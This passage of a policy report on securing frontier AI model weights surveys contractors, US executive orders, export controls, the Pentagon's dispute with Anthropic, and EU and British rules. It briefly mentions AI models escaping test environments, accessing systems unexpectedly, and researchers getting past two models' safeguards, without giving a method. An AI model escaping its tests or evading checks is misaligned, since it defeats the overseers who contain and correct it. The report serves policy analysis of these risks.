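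Anduril's advantage comes partly from its links to weapons and sensors and partly from how easily the armed forces can buy from it. In March 2026 the U.S. Army replaced more than 120 separate purchasing arrangements for Anduril's products with a single contract, which also covers computing equipment (U.S. Army, 2026). A new company would need years to become as easy to buy from.

Portable computers do little to protect a frontier developer. An Anduril executive told The Washington Times (2026) that its portable Menace computers could replace some of the data-centre capacity lost to Iranian attacks. They might do so for a military unit that needs one model and some maps, but a one-megawatt container would draw only about a thousandth as much power as Amazon's New Carlisle campus. Eric Davis, a programme manager at the Pentagon research agency DARPA, questions in a July article in The Washington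 Times (2026) whether forces need so much computing at the front or just more efficient methods.

Sending a model to the front also creates another copy of its weights, which an enemy might capture. Armada's chief executive told The Washington Times in April 2026 that the company's Galleon units can erase themselves and pass their data to another unit. That would help only if the unit received the command or detected the danger in time. OpenAI has so far avoided the problem because its February 2026 agreement with the Pentagon keeps its models on cloud networks and off battlefield devices, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI signs Pentagon deal for classified AI networks*.

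### How large the market is

Forbes estimated that security firms could earn up to $150 billion from AI data centres. It multiplied three numbers:

250,000 megawatts × $12 million per megawatt × 5% = $150 billion

The calculation multiplies three figures. The first is the power that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said he will need within eight years. The second is a property company's estimate of the cost of land, power and buildings, excluding chips. The third is security's share of construction costs, which John Bekisz of Guidepost Solutions, a consultancy that designs security for data centres, said could be "as much as" 5 per cent. The result is therefore the most the industry could earn if Altman built everything he hopes for. The same calculation for the 15.7 gigawatts at the 99 sites on Epoch AI's list gives $9.4 billion.

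Five per cent is probably too high for the largest sites. It comes to $30 million at 50 megawatts, which is not far above IronSite's top price for fences and barriers, and $600 million at one gigawatt. But the length of a fence grows with the square root of the area inside it, so a site with 20 times the area needs only about 4.5 times as much fence. If fences and barriers cost $20 million at 50 megawatts, they would cost about $90 million at one gigawatt, or 0.75 per cent of construction costs. Guards, cameras and stronger walls would have to cost another $510 million to bring the total to 5 per cent.

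Other evidence of demand also comes mostly from sellers. DroneShield and Echodyne told Forbes that data-centre operators had contacted them because of the Iranian strikes, and a Salute executive told Bloomberg Government of "an incredible uptick" in inquiries. Inquiries don't commit customers to buying, and neither article reports how many led to orders. Among buyers, Matt Garman, who runs AWS, told Forbes that the industry was "rethinking" cloud security, but AWS declined to comment to Bloomberg Government. Demand has probably risen, since owners had just seen drones damage their own buildings or a competitor's. The only large purchases on public record are government contracts, which are for the government's own needs.

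### What contractors have chosen to do

A search of news and company announcements found no contract in which a large defence contractor protects a frontier developer's weights or its American data centres. One may exist in secret, because a developer has good reason not to tell spies who guards its models. But contractors usually like to announce new customers, and they have announced several agreements with AI developers for other work.

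Defence contractors' agreements with AI companies are mostly about helping the government use AI. In June 2026 Booz Allen announced a partnership with OpenAI to adapt and deploy its models for defence, intelligence and commercial customers. ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen Hamilton, OpenAI Team Up to Accelerate Secure AI* lists similar arrangements with Leidos in January and Accenture's federal business in May. Booz Allen's engineers also get information about OpenAI's product plans, which helps them prepare their customers. But it also means that more outsiders know things a rival would like to steal.

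Contractors have a commercial reason to prefer helping government agencies use AI over protecting the companies that develop it. There are only a handful of frontier developers to protect, and a contractor that failed to prevent a theft could take much of the blame. By contrast, the Pentagon planned to offer ChatGPT to more than three million people through its own AI service, and many of its offices will need help to use it. Partnerships let a contractor earn money from customers it already knows.

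Contractors can expect years of income from hosting models in classified facilities, because an agency that has moved its data and staff into an accredited system will find it expensive to leave. The Leidos and CoreWeave plan is direct evidence that contractors want this business. The plan would also give developers a protected place to serve intelligence agencies, although the copies of their models that serve everyone else would remain in ordinary data centres.

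Contractors could also lobby for security requirements, which would force reluctant owners to buy protection. There is little public evidence that they are doing so. Calls for government action have come mainly from research groups. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, for example, told a House subcommittee in April 2026 that data-centre security deserved as much attention as construction. If Congress considers binding rules, the companies that stand to profit will probably join the debate.

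### AI developers as defence suppliers

AI developers have been moving into the contractors' business. In January 2024 OpenAI removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its policies, and a week later it was reported to be working on software for the Pentagon (Fortune, 2024). In June 2025 the US Army made executives from OpenAI, Meta and Palantir lieutenant colonels in a new reserve unit meant to bring Silicon Valley expertise into the armed forces (Axios, *Tech's dance with the Pentagon speeds up*, 2025).

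The following month the Pentagon signed contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026), which draws on more than 400 pages of documents that Biddle's publication obtained through a lawsuit, reports that the companies agreed to build prototypes for fighting, intelligence, logistics and decision-making. All four contracts also required the companies and the Pentagon to share information with each other. The developers were therefore helping to decide how the armed forces would use AI, much as an established contractor helps to shape a weapon before the military orders it.

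OpenAI's role grew after Anthropic fell out with the Pentagon over the permitted uses of Claude. OpenAI's February 2026 agreement covered classified networks and placed its engineers alongside government staff. On 2 November it hired Dan Driscoll, who had been Secretary of the Army until September. The Straits Times' *OpenAI taps former US army secretary Dan Driscoll for national security role* (2026) lists his title as senior counsellor for national security modernisation. He advises the company's leaders and explains to its teams what security agencies need. Vipers, in *OpenAI hires former army secretary Dan Driscoll to cybersecurity role*, links the appointment to OpenAI's wish to win government contracts and influence policy on military AI.

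Driscoll's job is to help sell and apply AI, and the announcement does not give him responsibility for protecting the company's weights. His knowledge could still help with that, as Nakasone's does. A developer that works on classified networks also gains cleared engineers and regular contact with people who track foreign spies, so it has less need for a contractor as a go-between. But military work may also make the buildings where it is done lawful targets in a war.

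The contracts are small compared with what developers and cloud companies spend on computing. The full $200 million would pay for about 0.5 per cent of the New Carlisle campus. Developers may hope for much larger orders later, and they have reason to want influence with a government that can restrict their products.

### Whether sellers exaggerate the threat

Companies that sell protection benefit when their customers are frightened. Bekisz's estimate of 5 per cent shows how a seller's claim can gain authority. He gave the figure to Forbes, and Guidepost Solutions then quoted the Forbes article in a marketing piece, *The Next AI Arms Race Is About Fortifying DataCenters*. Skopenow (2026), another seller, cited testimony to Congress and a survey in which more than half of data-centre professionals named human threats as their biggest security risk. The survey measured their opinions and did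 not count attacks.

Conflicts of interest can also affect more careful work. Lahav runs a company that sells AI security, and he helped write RAND's recommendations on how much security AI developers need. RAND consulted many other experts and published its methods, which limits the influence of any one author. But many of those experts also worked in security, because people outside the field know little about how a state would steal a model.

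The main reply to the objection is that if Congress or a developer ignored everyone who had earned money from defending against foreign states, it would be left with very few people who understood the problem. There is also independent evidence that the danger is real. Amazon confirmed the damage in the Gulf, although it had a commercial reason to play it down.

How much a seller's exaggeration of the risk matters depends on the price of the protection. Suppose a seller says that a site like New Carlisle, which cost about $39 billion, has a 5 per cent chance of destruction, when the true chance is 0.5 per cent. A measure that removed the danger would be worth about $2 billion on the seller's figure and $200 million on the true one. A $3 million counter-drone system would be worth buying on either figure, even if it removed only a small part of the risk. A $600 million package would seem worth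 buying on the seller's figure, but would cost about three times the most it could be worth on the true one.

Sellers' experience is a more trustworthy guide to how an attack would work than to how likely one is. Owners can buy cheap measures without settling how likely an attack is. Before they buy expensive ones, they should get a risk assessment from someone who isn't selling the equipment, and pay a separate team to try to defeat that equipment.

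### Who should pay

The owner should pay for ordinary protection, because it has the most property to lose and decides where to build. Almost all data-centre insurance excludes damage from war, according to a broker quoted in Forbes, so the owner usually can't pass that loss to an insurer. If taxpayers paid for security instead, companies would have less reason to avoid dangerous places where land and power are cheap.

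Customers also lose when a site fails, and the owner doesn't compensate them for everything. Forbes reports that Amazon refunded March charges to customers of the damaged region, at an estimated cost of $150 million. The refunds would not cover a bank's lost business or data with no other copy. Customers who need more protection can pay for copies in another region or for a better-defended service. The price need not rise much, since spending $600 million on security would add only about 1.5 per cent to the cost of a site like New Carlisle. An agency that wants a classified facility should pay for it in full, because other customers gain nothing from it.

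Jabbour (2026), of the World Economic Forum, argues that computing has become so important, and needs so much money and energy, that governments should treat it as a national utility. This supports public planning, but it doesn't necessarily mean taxpayers should pay for physical security at data centres. Electricity companies are utilities too, and they recover most of their costs from their customers.

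Taxpayers have a stronger reason to pay for missile defence and intelligence warnings, because these protect many people at once and companies cannot provide them. Taxpayers may also need to help pay for guarding weights. In the earlier example, a $200 million measure saved the developer $100 million on average and everyone else $400 million. The developer would not buy it alone, but would with a subsidy of slightly more than $100 million. If the government paid the whole bill, it would cover about $100 million that the developer should have been willing to pay itself.

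## How the US government asks, buys and compels

A government can get better protection for model weights by subsidising it, asking developers for it, making it a condition of buying their products, or requiring it by law. By December 2026 the Trump administration had used the last three methods on AI developers, though rarely to get them to protect their weights.

### The order of 2 June 2026

The administration's main request to frontier developers is an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It sets up a review in four steps:

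1. The NSA and other agencies devise classified tests of how well AI models can break into computer systems. The NSA's director decides which models are dangerous enough to count as covered frontier models.
2. A developer may ask whether a model it is still working on meets that threshold.
3. If the model does, the developer may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
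4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure can use the model to repair their systems early.

The order does not require developers to secure model weights. Its first section makes it US policy to protect American intellectual property from theft by adversaries, but the tasks in its later sections are for agencies, which must strengthen their own systems, prosecute people who use AI to break into computers, and form a clearinghouse with industry to find and repair software flaws. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* gives 2 July as the clearinghouse's deadline. The only passage on guarding a model requires protections against hackers and disloyal staff when the government itself has access.

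The order is therefore about what models can do, and it tests only their skill at hacking. A model that greatly speeds up AI research could fall below the threshold, even though a well-equipped rival would gain most from stealing one. The 30-day period also depends on a planned release. A developer that used its best model only internally would have no release date, but it could still ask the NSA for an assessment.

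Early access also gives spies another place to try to steal a model. On the earlier assumptions, someone who stole it 30 days before its release would gain about four months, compared with three if they stole it on the day of release. Officials can reduce this risk by testing the model on the developer's machines, since they can ask it questions without having a copy of the weights.

### How voluntary the review is

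Trump had planned to sign a nearly identical order on 21 May, with a 90-day review period. *Trump’s AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder* (Buntz, 2026) reports that he cancelled the ceremony hours beforehand, after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks called him to argue that such a long review would slow American developers in their race with China. The final order cuts the period to 30 days and states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a compulsory licence for developing or releasing them.

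Developers cannot opt out of the NSA's judgement on whether a model is a covered frontier model. Breaking Defense (2026) quotes Christopher Koopman, chief executive of the Abundance Institute, as saying that the label "isn't voluntary at all". A developer may not see the assessment, because the agencies share results only "as appropriate". WSGR Data Advisor (2026) adds that a developer would have little chance to challenge the label, since the evidence is classified and the order does not define the standard. The order attaches no penalty to the label, but a later rule or contract could.

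The administration has also kept the details of the scheme secret. The Office of Rep. Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages* quotes a White House official as saying that the agencies had finished the framework by the 1 August deadline and were discussing it with industry. In *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, Conner (2026) noted on 13 October that the public still hadn't seen the framework, and asked which models it covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

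The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the result the "functional equivalent of a licensing regime" and says Congress never authorised it. The text of the order doesn't support that description, since a developer could skip the review without breaking any rule in it. But a developer may feel it has little choice, because the same government can restrict its exports or stop buying from it. Ten days after Trump signed the order, his administration showed how quickly it could restrict a developer's exports.

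### The accord and the task force

On 29 September Trump and six companies signed an AI safety accord, which he called morally binding. According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*, the main commitments are for each company to monitor its models' capabilities through internal controls, set up a team to run those controls, work with outside auditors and have an independent committee supervise the team.

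The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. They met officials on 3 December to agree on dates, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By 31 December each company must have its team and auditor, and announce how it will check that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". By 31 January 2027 each must have minimum standards for its controls, and will aim to hold a committee meeting. The auditors may therefore start work a month before the companies have settled the standards they will be audited against.

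These commitments are meant to protect people from AI models, not to prevent theft of the models. The two aims overlap when a model itself might copy data out of the building, because controls that keep it inside a test environment also help to keep its weights there. But a company could meet every published commitment and still let hundreds of employees copy its weights.

The accord led to a new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence* (2026) reported his appointment on 4 October. At its first meeting, later that month, the group adopted a charter and asked the president's science advisers to study cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biological and other dual-use dangers, and the control of AI models, according to RedState's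 *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). The group has 120 days to report, so its recommendations are due in about the first half of February 2027.

Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that, under its charter, the task force will consider whether the law should require AI developers to tell the government about security breaches and hacking. This could help protect weights, because agencies can't look for a thief or warn other companies if the developer keeps the theft quiet. A reporting duty wouldn't help with thefts the developer never noticed, so it would work best alongside a rule on monitoring.

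Democrats in Congress doubt that the task force will achieve much. Representative Josh Gottheimer asked whether it would produce real protections or was a public-relations exercise. Clayton told CNBC that he already had a plan to carry out the accord. The dates agreed in December are some progress, but the White House has not described any penalty for a company that misses them.

### Security as a condition of sale

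A government can refuse to buy AI that its supplier does not protect. Section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, directs the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI it acquires. The framework covers the weights, source code and development methods behind a model. It must deal with disloyal staff, suppliers, tampering and theft, and set stricter requirements where a theft would do more harm. Congress also told the Pentagon to take account of attacks by the most capable foreign agencies.

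Section 1513 is much closer to RAND's security levels than the June order is, and it builds on the same NIST publications. It binds suppliers only indirectly. The Pentagon first has to put the framework into its purchasing rules, which will then apply to companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI under its contracts, so they could cover cloud companies as well as developers. The Pentagon was due to give Congress a progress report by mid-June 2026, but it does not appear to have published the framework or any contract terms by early December.

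Even a strict framework would cover only the AI that the Pentagon acquires, so a developer might keep its most valuable unreleased model outside the contract. The Pentagon's bargaining power depends on how much it spends. A developer with a contract worth up to $200 million would probably give it up rather than spend billions on SL5. It might accept SL3, which it needs for its own protection anyway.

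The fiscal 2027 act had added nothing by December because Congress was still negotiating it. The full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version by mid-October (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). In November the Democrats won both chambers and would take control in January. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) describes the bill's future as uncertain, mainly because of disputes over total defence spending and Iran. Senator Tim Kaine expected Congress to settle it together with the defence spending bill, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*.

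The Pentagon has also asked for $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding to Regular*. That is somewhat more than the estimated cost of the New Carlisle campus. On its own sites, the Pentagon could decide how to protect the buildings and the weights inside without needing a private owner's agreement. But the administration wanted to fund this through reconciliation, which lets the Senate approve spending by simple majority. The funding would need Democratic votes unless Republicans passed it before January.

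### Export controls on chips

Export controls are the US government's most developed means of compelling AI companies. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence for certain exports, and companies that export without one risk prosecution. *AI Foundation Models and National Security* (2025) cites this act and two other laws that give the president wide powers over AI companies. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president restrict foreign transactions after declaring an emergency. The Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act of 2018 lets the government block foreign investments, which could stop a rival from gaining access to a developer by investing in it instead of hacking it.

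The department mainly decides which AI chips need a licence by their processing performance:

performance = trillions of operations per second × bits in each number

An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is about 15,800. Since 2023 the main threshold for sales to China has been 4,800. To sell a chip that scores above the threshold, a company needs a licence, which the government can grant. In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell approved Chinese customers the H200, which scores about the same as the H100 but has more memory.

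Chip controls limit how widely a thief can use stolen weights, though an intelligence service could still find enough chips to run a model for itself. The controls work only if the department knows where the chips end up. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes allegations that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company and a major Nvidia customer, helped supply restricted chips to China. The affair led members of both parties to seek tighter controls in the fiscal 2027 defence act.

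### The brief control on weights

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration extended export controls to model weights. Its rule on AI diffusion covered models that had taken more than 10²⁶ operations to train, but exempted those with open weights. The model in the earlier example, with a trillion weights and 20 trillion training tokens, took 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, so it would have been just over the limit.

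Under the rule, owners needed a licence to send controlled weights to most countries. Companies based in the United States or a close ally did not need one if they met certain conditions, including security requirements for weights stored abroad. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the rule, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it, so the control on weights never had a chance to work.

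A licence requirement restrains the owner of the weights but not a thief. The Biden rule could still have helped prevent theft by reducing the number of copies in foreign data centres and setting security requirements for the rest. It would have done little to protect copies inside the United States, where most unreleased models are kept. The chip controls were easier to justify because customs officers can stop a physical chip, while weights can leave over a network.

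### The shutdown of two Claude models

The Trump administration still used export law against an AI model after the weight rule ended. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes how this happened in June 2026. Amazon's security researchers reportedly found a way around the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the Treasury secretary, and within 24 hours Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter.

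Lutnick's letter required a licence to provide either model to any foreign person, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company switched off both models for everyone and restored public access to Fable 5 on 30 June, after 18 days. Anthropic said the letter "did not provide specific details" of the security concern. It is not publicly known whether anyone independent had checked Amazon's findings.

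The legal basis was weak. US rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as a "deemed export". But when a customer in Paris asks Claude a question, they receive an answer, while the weights stay on the server. Rasser cites an analysis in the *Harvard Law Review* that makes this point about models on American servers. Legion LegalTech, a customer, sued on 23 June, arguing that emergency economic powers exclude informational materials and that Congress must clearly authorise so large a step. The second argument relied on the major questions doctrine, the principle behind the Supreme Court's February decision to strike down Trump's emergency tariffs.

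Rasser mainly objects that the government had no measured response available. He wants Congress to create an agency that would review models for 30 days before release and check urgent warnings within 72 hours. A narrow flaw might require only a repair and monitoring, while a grave one could justify a temporary ban, with written reasons and a right to go to court. This process would be much better than a decision that began with a competitor's private report. It would also cost far more than the government now spends, since CAISI has about 30 staff and has received about $30 million in total since 2024.

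The June letter shows that the government can cut off customers' access to a model within a day, but such an order does nothing to secure the weights.

### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president put government orders ahead of commercial ones, demand information from companies and pay them to expand production. With priority orders, a protected government cluster could get chips or electrical transformers before commercial buyers.

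In October 2023 President Biden used the power to demand information. His order made developers of the largest models report who held the weights and what physical and cybersecurity measures protected them. The order set no minimum standard, but it was the closest the federal government had come to a general rule on weight security. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

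A president might try to use the Defense Production Act to make a developer supply a model on the government's terms. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth reportedly threatened to use it this way against Anthropic. A court might well have stopped him, because the law is clearer about the order in which a company must fill its contracts than about whether the company must change its product. The act also has no specific rules on how a company should protect model weights.

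### State disclosure laws

States have gone further than the federal government in requiring developers to explain their security. California, New York and Illinois have passed AI laws, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu. California's has been in force since January 2026, and its most extensive requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue whose models took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. These developers must publish a safety framework that includes how they secure unreleased weights against theft or tampering by insiders and outsiders. New York's law is similar and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

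The focus on unreleased weights is sensible because those are the most valuable to a thief. Publication also makes a company's commitments easier to enforce, since California can fine a developer up to $1 million each time it fails to follow its own framework. But the state sets no minimum level of security, so a developer can comply by accurately describing modest measures. The developer can also leave out details that would help an attacker.

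California's rule on reporting incidents has a larger gap, because a developer has to report a theft of weights to the state only if the theft leads to death or injury. If a foreign agency copied a model and used it for spying, the rule would probably not require the developer to report it. The federal duty that Clayton's task force is considering would be more useful if it covered thefts regardless of the harm they had already caused.

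### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon can also use its buying power to punish a supplier. The clearest example is its dispute with Anthropic, which began over two limits on how the armed forces could use Claude.

The Pentagon started using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy that Anthropic had written for government customers. In September 2025 the Pentagon demanded that the model be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic told the court that it agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The Pentagon insisted that the government should decide how to use the model, as long as the use was legal.

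Trump and Hegseth publicly accused Anthropic of endangering national security in February 2026. On 4 March Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws, and the Pentagon began removing Claude from its systems. Hegseth had announced that companies using Anthropic's models could no longer do business with the Pentagon. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) describes a narrower restriction. Contractors may not use Anthropic's products in their work for the Pentagon, but the appeals court's ruling does not bar the products from the rest of the federal government. A contractor could therefore still use Claude for a commercial client, although keeping that work separate from its Pentagon work would be inconvenient.

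The Pentagon's first argument is about reliability. Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude and can change the model, so Claude might refuse a lawful task in the middle of an operation. Commanders cannot easily plan around software whose limits depend on another organisation's judgement. The Pentagon can also argue that elected leaders and the law, rather than a company's chief executive, should decide how the country fights.

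Anthropic replies that it stated its limits openly before the government signed. A customer who dislikes such terms can buy from someone else, as the Pentagon did when it turned to OpenAI. In Anthropic's view, the designation treats the company like a foreign saboteur over an honest contract disagreement. It also affects contractors that were not part of the dispute. The company says the designation was really meant to punish it for its public statements on AI safety. Remarks by Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, lend this some support. According to Rasser, he called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "a liar" with "a god-complex". Michael is now a vice-chair of the Super Intelligence Force.

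Two courts reached opposite results, partly because they applied different laws. The first law, 10 U.S.C. 3252, concerns the risk that an *adversary* may sabotage or subvert a system. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down the designation under that law and found that the Pentagon had violated Anthropic's right to free speech. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes her finding that the government had wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic". She saw no sign that officials had reason to believe the company would sabotage its model.

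The second law, 41 U.S.C. 4713, is broader, covering the risk that *any person* may sabotage a product, insert a malicious function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under this law by two to one. Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao took "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control". On that reading, whether the law applies depends on what Anthropic does, regardless of its motives. They accepted that the company might have noble intentions, but found it reasonable for the Pentagon to fear that it would restrict Claude further. They also rejected Anthropic's claim of retaliation and held that any procedural flaws had not affected the outcome.

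Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to Formosa Deportiva, she thought a supplier that enforces its limits openly and honestly does not pose this kind of risk. Her narrower reading seems better. Sabotage, malicious functions and stolen data all involve harming or deceiving the customer, and courts usually read a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the items before it. If "manipulate" covers any control over how a product works, the law could reach almost every software company that limits what its customers may do. The majority's strongest point is that Congress wrote "any person", so a supplier doesn't have to be a foreign enemy.

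On 13 October, Anthropic asked the court to reconsider the ruling, either with the same three judges or with all its active judges, and argued that it exposes every government contractor to this treatment. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to hear the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reported on 18 November that the government disagrees that the case raises questions of wide importance. No decision on the request was public by early December, so the ban under the second law remained in force.

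The Pentagon was entitled to stop buying Claude. The designation is much harder to defend, because the government could have protected its own operations by ending the contract and telling contractors which uses of Claude would interfere with military work. None of this concerned how well Anthropic guards its weights. The ban weakens the Pentagon's influence over how Anthropic does so, since the security terms that follow from section 1513 can bind only companies that supply the department with AI. The ban could also make other developers more cautious about sharing information with officials, and the June order relies on them to share it voluntarily.

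### What a president can do without Congress

*Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 30 November 2026) argues that the US government must treat developers' security as a national responsibility rather than a private business decision. A president can act faster than Congress and has strong legal powers over federal agencies and contracts, but weak ones over unwilling companies. The table applies this distinction to measures from other proposals and existing laws. Its judgements are estimates, and a court could disagree with some of them.

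| Measure | Could the president order it now? | What Congress might have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Classified warnings about planned attacks | Yes, to people with clearances | Nothing |
| Test attacks by the NSA or Cyber Command | Yes, if the company agrees | Power to test without consent |
| Minimum security for the Pentagon's AI suppliers | Yes, under section 1513 | Nothing |
| Reports on how developers protect weights | Probably, under the Defense Production Act | Clearer authority if a court objects |
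| Government vetting of staff who do only commercial work | Doubtful | Legal authority and money |
| Minimum security for every frontier developer | Probably not | A new law |
| Full-scale SL5 data centres | Only small pilot sites | Tens of billions of dollars |

The first four measures would be a reasonable start, and the government could begin most of them within months. Reports would show which developers were furthest behind, and test attacks would check the reports' accuracy. The president could also make cooperation more attractive by offering companies something in return, such as warnings about particular spies.

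The most important measure that requires legislation is a minimum security standard for every frontier developer. Contract terms would not bind a developer that does not sell to the Pentagon, and export law was written to control what leaves the country. A president who tried to use either to impose a general security rule would face the same objection as the June letter, that Congress had not clearly authorised it.

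The new Congress may be more willing to pass such a law. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and that more than half of voters in an exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. But Trump can still veto a bill, and most of the promises Lau and colleagues describe are for investigations. A law on weight security would also compete with tighter chip controls and complaints about data centres, which voters are more likely to have noticed.

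## Europe, China and the Gulf states

European Union law already places a general duty on developers to secure their most capable models. Congress would need to pass a similar law to create such a duty in the United States. Britain has concentrated on data centres, China on its staff and chips, and the Gulf states on meeting the conditions for buying American hardware.

### The European duty to secure models

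Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" to "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Training the trillion-weight model in the earlier examples would take twelve times that many.

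The article does not define "adequate". Developers can meet the duty by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) or by other means, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). A company that signs the Code must write a "Security Goal" listing the attackers its defences are meant to stop. The list must include non-state outsiders, insiders, and "other expected threat actors".

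The Code therefore neither names states as threats nor excludes them. A developer that expects a foreign intelligence service to try to steal its model should list that service as a threat. After the American warnings of 2026, OpenAI or Anthropic could hardly deny expecting such an attempt. But each developer writes its own security goal, and a less careful company could argue that it is too obscure to interest spies.

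The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) required security of at least RAND's SL3 level against "well-resourced and motivated non-state-level adversaries". It also covered training methods, data and code. The final Code drops the SL3 minimum, and its security commitment mentions only the models and their physical infrastructure. A developer that protected its weights well could therefore probably comply even if it protected its know-how badly.

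The Code's detailed measures are still fairly demanding. They include a register of every stored copy of the weights, strong encryption, background checks, limits on output rates and tests of whether staff follow the rules. The Code calls for confidential computing, which RAND puts at SL4, "as appropriate". The measures don't require isolated storage or output limits built into hardware, so a company could follow all of them and fall short of SL4.

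The requirements for protecting buildings are much less extensive. Signatories must restrict entry to data centres and inspect them for intruders and unauthorised devices. The commitment covers unauthorised access, release and theft, so it does not require spare cooling, blast walls or drone detection.

The security commitment exempts a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. This makes sense for an ordinary model, since a thief would gain little by stealing it. The exemption works less well for a model that is mediocre overall but unusually good at hacking, because the commitment does not say how to compare models with different strengths.

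### The Commission's questions to developers

The Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026. On 24 August it sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia and covered safety, security and training, according to Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026). Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that some developers got no request because the Commission had already been talking to them.

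In October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms were among those asked. Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) gives the maximum fine for inadequate security as €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Next Web notes that a company can also be fined for refusing to answer.

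A fine of this size could change a developer's decision about security. In the earlier example, a $200 million measure saved the developer only $100 million on average. If the developer had $20 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $600 million. The measure would then be worth buying if skipping it created more than a one-in-six chance of that fine.

By November the Commission had shifted its attention towards models that escape from tests, and it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many such incidents there had been and which had affected Europe. Virkkunen said the Commission had learned of some from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Newsit, relaying Bloomberg's unnamed sources, reports that formal proceedings could begin in December or January. The Commission confirmed only that it was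 assessing the companies' answers.

European oversight has some gaps. The AI Act does not cover military uses, as the head of the Commission's AI Office acknowledged in Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models*. Newsit also mentions exemptions for research, which make it less clear how far the Act covers a model that a company uses only internally. Signatories to the European Commission's Code must describe their security to the AI Office, but they can redact whatever their own national security laws require. The US government could therefore prevent the AI Office from learning how an American developer protects its model weights.

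*AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models* (Bertuzzi, 2026) describes draft rules that would let the Commission examine source code, weights and the infrastructure that hosts them. These inspections could create another copy for a spy to find. Inspectors could avoid this by working on the developer's machines, as with the American pre-release tests.

### Critical infrastructure in Britain

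In September 2024 the British government designated data centres as critical national infrastructure, a status that energy and water already had. A team of senior officials would watch for threats, and operators would get priority access to the National Cyber Security Centre and coordinated support from the emergency services. The designation placed no obligations on owners.

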